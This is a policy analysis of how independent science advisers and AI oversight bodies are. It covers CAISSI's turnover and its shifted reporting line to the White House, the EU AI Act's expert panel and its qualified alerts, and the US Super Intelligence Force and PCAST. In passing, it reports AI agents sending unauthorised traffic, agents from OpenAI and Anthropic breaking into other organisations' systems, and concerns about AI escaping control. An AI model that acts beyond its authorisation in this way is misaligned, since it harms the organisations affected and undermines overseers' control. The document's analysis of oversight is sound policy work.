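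Monarez told a Senate committee on 17 September that Kennedy had told her on 25 August to resign unless she promised to approve whatever the new vaccine committee recommended and dismissed career officials responsible for vaccine policy. She said she refused and told him he could dismiss her if he did not trust her. Kennedy had already told senators that he did not demand advance approval. He said he asked Monarez whether she was a trustworthy person and she said no.

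Jim O'Neill, Kennedy's deputy, replaced her as acting director. By November 2026 Erica Schwartz held the post, according to Jaxen. No court appears to have ruled on the removal, and a lawsuit would have had little chance, since the president could dismiss a director without any particular reason, even one the Senate had confirmed.

Thirty days' notice might have made a difference in Monarez's case. Counted from 27 August, it would have kept her in office until 26 September, after the vaccine committee's meeting on 18 and 19 September. Senators could also have heard her evidence and decided whether to object while she still held the post.

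### Ricardo Galvão, August 2019

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) tracks deforestation in the Amazon by satellite. The physicist Ricardo Galvão became its director in 2016 for a four-year term. In mid-2019 INPE's rapid alerts showed a sharp rise in clearing, with the area cleared in June 88% larger than a year earlier. On 19 July President Jair Bolsonaro told foreign journalists that the figures were false and suggested that Galvão might be working for a campaign group. The next day Galvão defended the data in the press and called the president's behaviour cowardly.

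On 2 August, after meeting the science minister, Marcos Pontes, Galvão announced that he was losing his job. He said that his remarks about the president had made his position untenable. Bolsonaro himself had complained that the data damaged Brazil's reputation abroad. His environment minister also argued that the monthly alerts were a poor basis for comparing one year with another. He was partly right, because INPE designed the alerts to guide inspectors and measures annual losses with a slower, more detailed survey. But that survey, published in November, also showed that deforestation had risen, by about 30%, to 9,762 square kilometres in the year to July.

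An air force officer, Darcton Policarpo Damião, ran the institute until the government appointed a permanent director in 2020. In January 2023, the new government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva put Galvão in charge of CNPq, the federal agency that funds research.

Galvão was forced out with about a year left in his fixed term. For-cause protection might not have saved him either, because a government could have called his public attack on the president misconduct, and a court might have agreed. The government's case would have been much weaker if he had defended the figures without attacking the president's character. An adviser with for-cause protection should therefore answer even an unfair attack with evidence about the subject.

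### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

In the United States, Congress can no longer rely on for-cause protection for officials who exercise executive power. The case behind this change began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told Slaughter that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

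On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the statutory protection was unconstitutional. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use that power must answer to him, and he must be free to remove them. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and the majority treated all of this as executive power. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the commission's members. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the ruling "grievously wrong" in her dissent.

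The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, differently. On the same day, it ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, could stay in her job while her case continued. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration had not let her argue her case before dismissing her. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reads the ruling as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's distinct history, and an AI adviser could not claim a similar one.

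The effect of *Slaughter* on an adviser depends on the post's powers and its place in government. A chief scientific adviser who only writes reports does not make rules or sue anyone, and Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. However, he wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". An adviser inside the White House who was protected from dismissal would invite a challenge on that ground, and the president would have a fair chance of winning.

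The position of the director of a testing centre such as CAISSI, which has had two directors in 2026, is less certain. The director works under the commerce secretary and may therefore count as an "inferior officer", someone with limited authority whom a more senior official supervises. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has twice let Congress restrict the removal of certain inferior officers appointed by heads of department. *Slaughter* did not expressly overrule those decisions, but its reasoning casts doubt on them. It may also affect the job security of ordinary civil servants, including the centre's testers.

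In American law, advisers whose findings have more authority can be given less protection from dismissal. If Congress let the centre demand models from developers or block a release, the director would clearly be using executive power and would be harder to protect. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* supports this. The Court upheld the appointment of a health panel whose recommendations bind insurers, largely because the health secretary could remove its members at will and block their recommendations.

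Congress can avoid this problem by placing a protected adviser in its own branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. An adviser on AI there could publish without fear of being dismissed by the president. But the adviser would see few White House drafts, and the Supreme Court has ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

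### The case for easy removal

Voters can remove a minister but not an adviser. If a protected adviser obstructs a policy that the public voted for, or gives bad advice that ministers feel unable to reject, the public has nobody to punish. Roberts makes a similar point about agencies, that it is hard to know whom to blame when several people share power. He also argues that protecting an official from the president does not free the official from politics, because it often makes the official more dependent on Congress.

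Kennedy's department could use this argument to defend replacing the vaccine committee. Otherwise, an elected government would have had to work until 2028 with a committee whose majority was chosen by its predecessor and whose votes determine what insurers must cover. The argument would have been stronger if he had replaced the members with people of comparable expertise.

A minister also has to be able to speak frankly to an adviser. President Ulysses Grant asked Congress in 1869, "What faith can an Executive put in officials forced upon him?" A minister who distrusts a protected adviser will consult somebody else, and the adviser will lose access despite keeping the title.

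Protection from dismissal also covers advisers who are bad at the job. A rule that protected Tizard would also have protected Lindemann, whose bombing estimates Tizard disputed. An adviser on AI may also have outdated knowledge without having done anything wrong, which isn't grounds for dismissal under misconduct rules.

These arguments are strongest for officials who make decisions. A chief scientific adviser leaves the decision to the minister, so voters still know whom to blame. The argument from trust applies mainly to advisers who see a minister's confidential plans. The head of a testing institute needs the minister's trust much less, because the test results have to be right whether or not the two get on. A government can deal with poor or outdated advisers by appointing them for a single term of about four years and listing causes for dismissal that include persistent failure to do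 the job.

### Which protections survive

A prime minister should be able to dismiss a personal adviser on AI at any time, but could still be required to publish a reason within a few days. A vague reason would satisfy this requirement, but journalists and MPs could check whether a specific one was true.

If a chief scientific adviser holds a statutory post, the law can set a fixed term and require the minister to give parliament written reasons and 30 days' notice before a dismissal. These protections are compatible with democratic control because the minister still makes the final decision. The adviser should stay in office during the 30 days, with full access to papers and the right to appear before a parliamentary committee. If the minister alleges misconduct, the government could suspend the adviser's access and let a deputy take over. The notice rule should also require the minister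 to consult the GCSA, as the Campaign for Science and Engineering proposed after Nutt's dismissal.

The head of a testing institute has the best claim to for-cause protection. Britain could provide it by statute, since Parliament can limit ministers' powers and *Slaughter* does not apply there. The statute should limit the causes to misconduct, incapacity and persistent failure to perform the job, and state that an unwelcome result does not count as any of them. An independent panel could decide whether the evidence supports the charge.

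In the United States, published reasons are the safest of these protections because they do not delay the president. A president could now challenge even a 30-day notice requirement by arguing that it limits a power that belongs to him alone. Congress can still control what happens after a removal. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which stop a board from acting with too few members, and the Senate can refuse to confirm replacements. Congress could also keep a balance rule like the one in the vaccine case and add what that law lacked, a clear remedy if the minister breaks it. One such remedy would let the previous members serve until a lawful successor takes each seat.

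### Resignations, empty seats and silence

When a government dismisses one adviser, others may decide to leave or keep quiet. Resignations are easier to establish than silence. Debra Houry, the CDC's chief medical officer, and the heads of two of the agency's centres resigned on the day Monarez was removed, giving political interference with science among their reasons. Members of Britain's drugs council also resigned over Nutt's dismissal. Those who resigned had already been worried about how ministers used their advice, so the dismissals probably hastened their departure without being the only cause.

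Vacancies are just as visible but harder to interpret. The vaccine committee has no working membership because of a court order and Kennedy's response to it, so its empty seats don't show that qualified scientists are refusing to serve. To find out whether they are, somebody would have to compare the number and quality of applicants before and after June 2025.

Self-censorship leaves the least evidence. INPE kept publishing deforestation data after Galvão left, so his removal did not silence it. In July 2020, days after another set of bad figures came out, the government moved Lubia Vinhas from her post coordinating INPE's Earth observation work. The ministry called this part of a reorganisation. The institute's 2021 annual estimate was dated 27 October but came out only on 18 November, after that year's UN climate conference had ended. The documented dates suggest political control over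 publication, but they do not show whether any scientist softened a finding.

The evidence for what Kennedy demanded of Monarez is still mainly testimony. Both gave their accounts in public, and each had a reputation to defend. A senator suggested at her hearing that somebody had recorded the meeting, but later said he had been mistaken. Monarez lost her job three weeks before the new committee met, which fits her account but also fits a simple breakdown of trust.

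Well-known dismissals are also a biased sample of cases in which advisers came under pressure. The public heard about Monarez and Galvão because they refused to back down. An adviser who gives in to the same pressure stays in the job, so there is no dismissal to investigate. A parliamentary committee could look for such cases by interviewing every departing adviser in private and comparing their first drafts with the advice that ministers received.

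## Checking a post for lost independence, with the US AI testing centre as the example

Few people can compare an adviser's drafts with the final advice. Journalists, most legislators and the public have to rely on visible signs. Six of these suggest that a post or an institute may be losing its independence, though each can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to ask next |
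|---|---|---|
| Turnover and vacancies | Better offers elsewhere, or a slow search | Did the person give a reason for leaving, and is anyone looking for a successor? |
| Reports that stop | Nothing is finished, or the results are secret | What has the body completed, and on what date? |
| A changed reporting line | The new superior needs the advice sooner | Can the new superior edit findings or hold them back? |
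| Omission from a programme within its remit | The parent department takes part on its behalf | Does anyone from the body attend? |
| A budget out of proportion to its task | The legislature set the budget before the task grew | Has the government asked for more? |
| Public statements that depart from its findings | Ministers had other evidence or other reasons | Did they say what the body had found? |

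Counting the signs would be misleading, because one event can produce several of them. When a director resigns, reports may stop for a few months because nobody is there to approve them, so the two signs are one piece of evidence. The order of events also matters, since a budget that was already small before a quarrel with ministers can't be a punishment for it. The last sign is visible only while the body still publishes, because people need its findings to compare with a minister's claims.

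CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, showed the first five signs to some degree in 2026. The quality of the evidence varies a good deal.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns becomes director and is out within days; Chris Fall replaces him | Press reports for the reason |
| About April | The commerce secretary invites two White House officials to help manage the centre | One unnamed official |
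| July | The White House launches Gold Eagle without naming the centre as a participant | Press report |
| 17 July | The centre publishes an assessment of a Chinese model | Official |
| 20 July | News of Fall's resignation; Arvind Raman becomes acting director | Official, but with no reason given |
| August | Congress starts asking why the centre's reports have stopped | Press report |
| By mid-October | The centre has its third name | Official |
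| 12 October | News of a plan to move three senior staff to the White House | Unnamed officials |
| 8 November | News that staff now answer informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |
| By mid-November | The centre publishes guidance on handling incidents | Official |

### Three names and a mixed remit

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Under President Biden it was the US AI Safety Institute, and it tested some models jointly with Britain's AISI before their release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it under its current name in June 2025, according to NIST's website. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the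 department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the change more than cosmetic because the emphasis moved from safety to standards and innovation.

The centre was using its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, by mid-October 2026. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the fullest account of the centre's troubles.

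The centre's remit is better evidence of lost independence than its new name, since AISI also dropped the word "safety" and went on testing models. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the centre the job of evaluating risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. But it also makes the centre industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and expects it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. A test result that embarrassed an American developer could encourage such regulation. This conflict of duties limits the centre's independence whatever happens to its staff.

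### Burns and Fall

Burns lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight reignites*. The Indian newspaper Financial Express, citing The Washington Post, says he had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. AP says he was fired, so in both accounts he did not choose to leave.

A conflict of interest is a reasonable innocent explanation, because a director who had recently worked for Anthropic would have been testing models from his old employer and its competitors. But a government worried about such ties normally checks for them before appointing somebody, and it could have asked Burns to leave the Anthropic tests to a deputy. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. One way to tell whether it was applying a conflict rule or acting on a grudge is to see whether it holds candidates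 from OpenAI, Google or xAI to the same standard. Nobody can make that comparison yet, because Burns is a single case.

Fall was a safer choice politically. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and the Commerce Department said in April that he brought "the scientific leadership needed" for the job. Financial Express cites a Politico report that Fall was behind the talks with Anthropic in June about restoring access to models that were under export controls. News of his resignation came on 20 July, about three weeks after the controls ended.

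The accounts of his departure are hard to reconcile. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration gave no reason. According to Financial Express, Axios reported that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been considering candidates for several weeks. If that is right, the resignation is almost no evidence of political pressure. However, the department's praise in April does not sound like a description of a stopgap.

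Raman, an engineer, became director of NIST only on 30 June, and he now runs the centre as well. When AP reported on 8 November, the centre had been without a permanent head for 111 days, and no appointment seems to have been announced by early December. The search may well be slow, because the best candidates are likely to have worked for a developer, and after what happened to Burns they have reason to wonder whether their old employer will be in favour next year. Even if the government had a good reason to remove Burns, doing so probably made the post harder to fill.

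### Which reports stopped

AP reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began to ask why it had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. But NIST's website shows that the centre did not stop publishing entirely. In early June, the centre's newest item there was an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. By mid-November, NIST had added an assessment of another Chinese model, an item on joint work with AISI, and guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The guidance carries the centre's new name, so the centre was still publishing something in the autumn.

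The second Chinese model was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it on their own computers. The centre finished its work on 8 July and published the results nine days later. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of an American model from December 2025, about six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of one from February 2026. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, but it seemed harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models the centre had tested. The full assessment explains its methods in appendices, so other researchers can check them.

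It is mildly reassuring that the centre published a mixed verdict on a Chinese model without much delay, in a month when the administration was arguing about whether to restrict such models. But an unflattering result about a Chinese company does not harm any American company. NIST's pages name the developer in three of the centre's evaluations since June 2025, and all three are of Chinese companies' models (two from DeepSeek, and GLM-5.2). The joint work with AISI may have covered American models. A better test of independence would be whether the centre publishes a critical report on a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

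The lack of published results may have an innocent explanation. The centre helps test unreleased models under the June executive order, where nobody has to publish the results, so it may have been doing more work while publishing less. But somebody decided to keep the results confidential, and if that was the White House, the centre has lost control over publication even though nobody altered a finding. Classification doesn't fully explain the lack of results either, because NIST's page says the centre leads *unclassified* evaluations. Companies' trade secrets may be the obstacle, but a short public summary could leave those out.

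The halt also makes the sixth sign almost impossible to check. The closest example is Lutnick's decision in June to restrict Anthropic's models, which seems to conflict with the praise the centre's researchers reportedly gave the original safeguards. But only Anthropic has reported that praise, and weak safeguards may not have been Lutnick's only concern. A two-page public report from the centre would have shown whether there was a contradiction.

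### Gold Eagle and the move towards the White House

Gold Eagle is a White House initiative, launched in July, to coordinate the reporting of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV reported that the named participants included the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security and that CAISSI was "notably absent". Cybersecurity is within the centre's remit, so the omission fits the checklist, but it is the weakest of the signs. The centre is part of Commerce and could take part through it, and a list of departments would not normally include a small unit inside one of them. The attendance list for Gold Eagle's meetings would be better evidence.

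The reporting line is more serious, and the two main accounts of it differ. On 12 October, CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report by the news site The Information that the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to the same report, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. AP reported four weeks later that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a single White House office.

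The two accounts may describe stages of the same change, or one may be wrong in its details. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department has confirmed either version. The Information's source for the planned move was a White House official, who defended it as a way to fix poor coordination with Commerce, while AP relied on two former officials who feared repercussions for current staff. People with such different interests are unlikely to have invented the same story. Some of the centre's staff probably now answer to the White House, but it is much less certain how many do, to whom they answer, or what their formal status is.

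AP calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, which makes the change sound larger than it is. Lutnick, a political appointee, had already renamed the centre and changed its mission. But the move may remove the layer between the testers and politicians. A director of NIST, as the head of a scientific agency, can tell a minister that a result is not ready or that a sentence overstates it. Testers who take their drafts straight to the White House have no director to do this for them.

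The choice of superiors also matters. Kratsios is the president's science adviser, so it makes sense for him to see test results. Cairncross's office was reportedly behind the September request to delay AISI's access to new models, so he has a policy to defend on who may test which models. It would be awkward for him if British testers were found to have caught something the Americans missed.

### A budget of $10 million

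Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AP puts this at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which would give AISI roughly $80 million. The ratio is not an official British figure, and the two budgets may cover different things, such as grants to outside researchers. Even if AISI had half that much, it would have four times the American centre's money.

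If anything, the American centre has the harder job. It is supposed to test the models of the leading American developers, assess Chinese ones, help write standards and represent the country abroad. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, thought even $20 million a year would not be enough.

The budget is weak evidence, though, that the centre has lost independence from the White House. Congress sets it, and the fiscal year began in October 2025, well before Burns's removal or the order on pre-release testing. The budget's effect on the centre's independence from the companies is more worrying. A centre that can't afford enough computing power or specialists has to borrow them from developers, and Anthropic promised in June to supply computing power for the government's tests. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and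 support. A developer may sincerely want a competent government tester, but the centre would be in a stronger position if the money came from Congress.

Obernolte's bill would help with this. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte proposed raising the figure to $100 million, which would put the centre's funding slightly above AP's implied figure for AISI, but he withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a larger sum. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

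### Congress since the November election

Obernolte's bill does not seem to have reached a floor vote. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold majorities in both houses of the next Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders are promising to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry.

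Other bills would change the centre's role. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would probably make the centre more important. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make it less important. Developers would have to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, for a 30-day review that it could extend by another 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but the NSA would do the testing. Mandatory access would be a large gain for the government, though an intelligence agency is unlikely to publish much of what it finds.

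The administration is relying partly on the companies. On 3 December its AI task force met the firms that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. The firms agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had already asked, in comments to AP, what role government testing has if the largest companies run their own evaluations or hire outsiders to run them.

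### Two readings, and how to tell them apart

Critics of the new reporting line fear that the White House will alter the centre's findings or mute them to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told AP that the administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for secrecy and gives less attention to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He also objected that officials are not explaining decisions with major consequences for the public.

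Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being near the president. Britain offers some support for this, as the prime minister quickly considered AISI's November letter. But the public saw the letter because Burnham asked for it to be published. If an American president received a similar warning and kept it private, the centre would have influence without the public learning of the warning.

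The two readings are therefore compatible. A well-funded centre with a desk in the White House could still have its reports held back, so a bigger budget request in early 2027 would confirm the second group's hopes without resolving the first group's concern. Appointing a permanent director would not resolve it either, unless published terms let the director release findings without White House approval.

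The strongest evidence in the centre's favour would be a prompt report criticising a new American model. The GLM-5.2 assessment, published nine days after it was completed, gives a rough standard for promptness. If the centre publishes an unwelcome finding on an American model about as quickly, the critics' fear will look exaggerated. If reports on Chinese models keep appearing within days while those on American models take months or never come out, the critics will have a strong case, though they would need to allow some extra time for removing trade secrets.

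Proof that findings were altered would have to come from inside the government. From January, congressional committees can ask Burns and Fall to testify, request the centre's drafts, and compare them with what the White House received or published. If a conclusion was changed without a scientific reason, that would prove the critics right. Matching conclusions would be evidence against the critics, but only if the committees also asked the testers whether anyone had told them what not to test.

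A third possibility is that the White House gives the centre's work to others, without silencing or promoting the centre. The Gold Eagle list, the bill favouring the National Security Agency and the accord's private auditors all suggest this, although each is weak evidence by itself. The clearest confirmation would be for the government to review a major American release without the centre's testers.

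## Turning advice into oversight of frontier AI

Publishing a test result changes an AI model only if someone acts on the finding, and governments differ in whether anyone must. European Union law sets out how a scientific warning can lead to formal action, while Britain and the United States rely mostly on ministers and officials choosing to act.

### Five steps

To oversee a frontier model, someone has to learn of a risk, judge how serious it is, tell someone who can act, get an answer, and restrict or stop the model if the answer isn't good enough. An adviser can take only some of these steps alone.

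| Step | What an adviser can do | What needs somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the risk | Read test results, incident reports and government papers | A law or agreement that makes the developer share them |
| Judge it | Weigh the evidence and say how uncertain it is | Testers, if nobody has run the right test |
| Tell someone able to act | Brief a minister or warn a regulator | A minister or regulator who has a relevant power |
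| Compel an answer | Ask, and publish the fact that no reply came | A regulator or court that can punish silence, or a law that makes the minister reply |
| Restrict or stop | Recommend it | A minister, regulator or court acting under a law |

A warning can get lost between any two of these steps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), drawing on a UN panel's report, recounts that some OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. An adviser who heard about the traffic in May could have asked for an earlier audit but could not have ordered one.

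Courts can order a company to produce documents, and American courts may soon do so more often. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators and congressional committees among those investigating alleged harms from AI. But courts usually act after somebody claims harm, so they are a poor way to prevent a first accident.

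In some industries, one body handles most of the steps. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. No government body does all of this for frontier AI, so the links between separate bodies matter more.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest existing link between expert opinion and formal action. Article 68 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the European Commission selects for their knowledge of AI. The Commission appointed 60 experts in early June 2026, according to La Tecnica della Scuola's *AI Scientific Panel e Advisory Forum dell’Unione Europea Che ricaduta sulla scuola?*. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* explains that they advise the AI Office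 and national authorities on subjects including how to evaluate models and which to classify as especially risky.

Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists all the panel's members and gives some of its rules. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and no country may have more than three nationals on the panel. The members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024.

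Under the Act, members must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, take instructions from no one, and each publish a declaration of interests. Brundage's old job doesn't break these rules, because they cover only present ties. That limit seems right, since a panel without anyone who had worked at a developer would know less about how developers behave. Members are less independent of the Commission, which chose them and decides after two years whether to keep them. A member who wants a second term therefore has some reason not to embarrass it.

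One member may also be unusually close to the AI Office. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become Lead Scientific Adviser, a post the Commission planned in 2024 for the AI Office. His name is also on the panel's list. If he holds both positions, he advises the Office while belonging to the body that is supposed to warn it from outside. This is a small problem, since the panel has 59 other members, and he could withdraw when it discusses a warning.

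The panel's most important power is the qualified alert. Article 90 allows the panel to send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The company behind a model classified this way has extra duties to test it, secure it and report serious incidents. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company. It can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative, so the panel doesn't have to wait for the Office to ask a question.

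If the panel needs information from a developer, it can send a reasoned request to the Commission, which may use its legal power to demand the information or turn the request down. The panel cannot demand the information itself.

After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, but Article 90 does not oblige it to open an investigation, sets no deadline and requires no public reply. The Commission must inform the board of member states' representatives before using those powers, and the AI Office must tell the board about any measures that follow.

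The Act specifically allows the Commission to evaluate a model in response to an alert. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Yet Article 90 gives the expert panel that sent the alert no right even to a published answer. A short amendment could give the Commission, say, ten working days to tell the panel what it will do and why, and to publish as much of the reply as security allows.

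The panel does not seem to have issued an alert by early December 2026, but this is not officially confirmed, and the Commission could have received one without announcing it. The panel is not reported to have prompted the Commission's first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates these to 29 August and describes two sets. In the first, the Commission asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

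On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to the news site Arab48. Arab48 describes the 30 companies' answers as being about safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account links that figure to the copyright requests. Arab48 also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, cited the panel's recommendations in defending the Act's ability to deal with AI systems that escape control. So far, the panel appears to have worked mainly through ordinary advice.

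People outside the panel have fewer routes to the AI Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with a developer and another for companies that build products on its model. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. A national chief scientific adviser, or a British tester who found something alarming, does not clearly fit any of these routes and would probably have to persuade a panel member to raise the matter. Two of the three Italians on the panel work at Oxford and Cambridge, which may make that easier.

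### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States has no equivalent of the qualified alert. It has a task force of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 and which reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump's announcement mentioned no legal powers, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing giving the Force a role in enforcing the voluntary safety accord that six companies had signed five days earlier.

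Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. Its vice chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the director of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, are also members. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force will find it difficult to recommend a delay under a leader who holds this view.

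Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force formally adopted its charter on 15 October. According to earlier press accounts of the charter, the Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks and opportunities. It will review how companies now tell the government about hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements that need no new legal authority. Officials told the Journal that the Force would leave the management of risk mainly to industry. The charter also allows the work to continue beyond 120 days or pass to a government agency.

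Counting from Trump's announcement, the 120 days end on 1 February 2027. Counting from the adoption of the charter, they end on 12 February.

According to Hindustan Times, the charter asks whether the law should require AI developers to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would be a step towards compelling developers to answer. But according to the White House's account of the Force's first meeting, in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, members did not discuss any new laws or rules. They agreed to develop "protocols and mechanisms" for developers to give early warnings. A protocol could have specified whom OpenAI should email about the Australian Medicare breach, but without legal force it could not have been used to punish the company for taking 83 days to do so.

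At the same meeting, the Force decided to commission the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on AI risks. The report will cover concerns including cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

### Who sits on the science council

The science council (PCAST) is the modern successor to the committee that Nixon abolished in 1973. The executive order that set it up, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, allows up to 24 members. Trump named the first 13 on 25 March 2026. Almost all of them are current or former chief executives of technology companies, as Taylor (2026) noted in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. The co-chairs are David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

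| Members named in March 2026 | Company or institution | Interest in a report on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Sergey Brin | Meta, Google | Their companies train frontier models |
| Jensen Huang, Lisa Su, Michael Dell | Nvidia, AMD, Dell Technologies | They sell the chips and computers that AI runs on |
| Larry Ellison, Safra Catz | Oracle (Catz is a former chief executive) | Oracle rents out computing power |
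| Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam, David Friedberg | Technology investors | Depends on what they own |
| Jacob DeWitte, Bob Mumgaard | Nuclear and fusion energy companies | Data centres need electricity |
| John Martinis | University of California, Santa Barbara | None obvious |

The list comes from a White House announcement quoted in Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Martinis, a physicist, is the only academic researcher on it. In *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, counts four members with doctorates and doubts that the council has enough experience of science or policy for its task.

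Three of the six companies in the September safety accord have somebody on the council that will assess whether AI is under control. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord for their companies, and Google's chief executive signed for Google. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems this year, have nobody among the 13, so some of their competitors will be judging them. Sacks co-chairs the council and is also an outside participant in the Force, which commissioned the council's report.

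The council's members know a great deal about how companies build and pay for AI, and the council can consult outside scientists. But it is a poor example of a mixed panel because nearly all of its members' businesses, though they compete with one another, would lose money if the government slowed AI development. A report that named its scientific contributors, cited evidence that readers could check and recorded disagreements would partly answer this objection.

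Neither report appears to have come out by early December. The White House told AP in November that Trump had commissioned the council's report, and NDTV's account of the first meeting gives no deadline for it. The Force would need the council's findings by January to use them in its own report.

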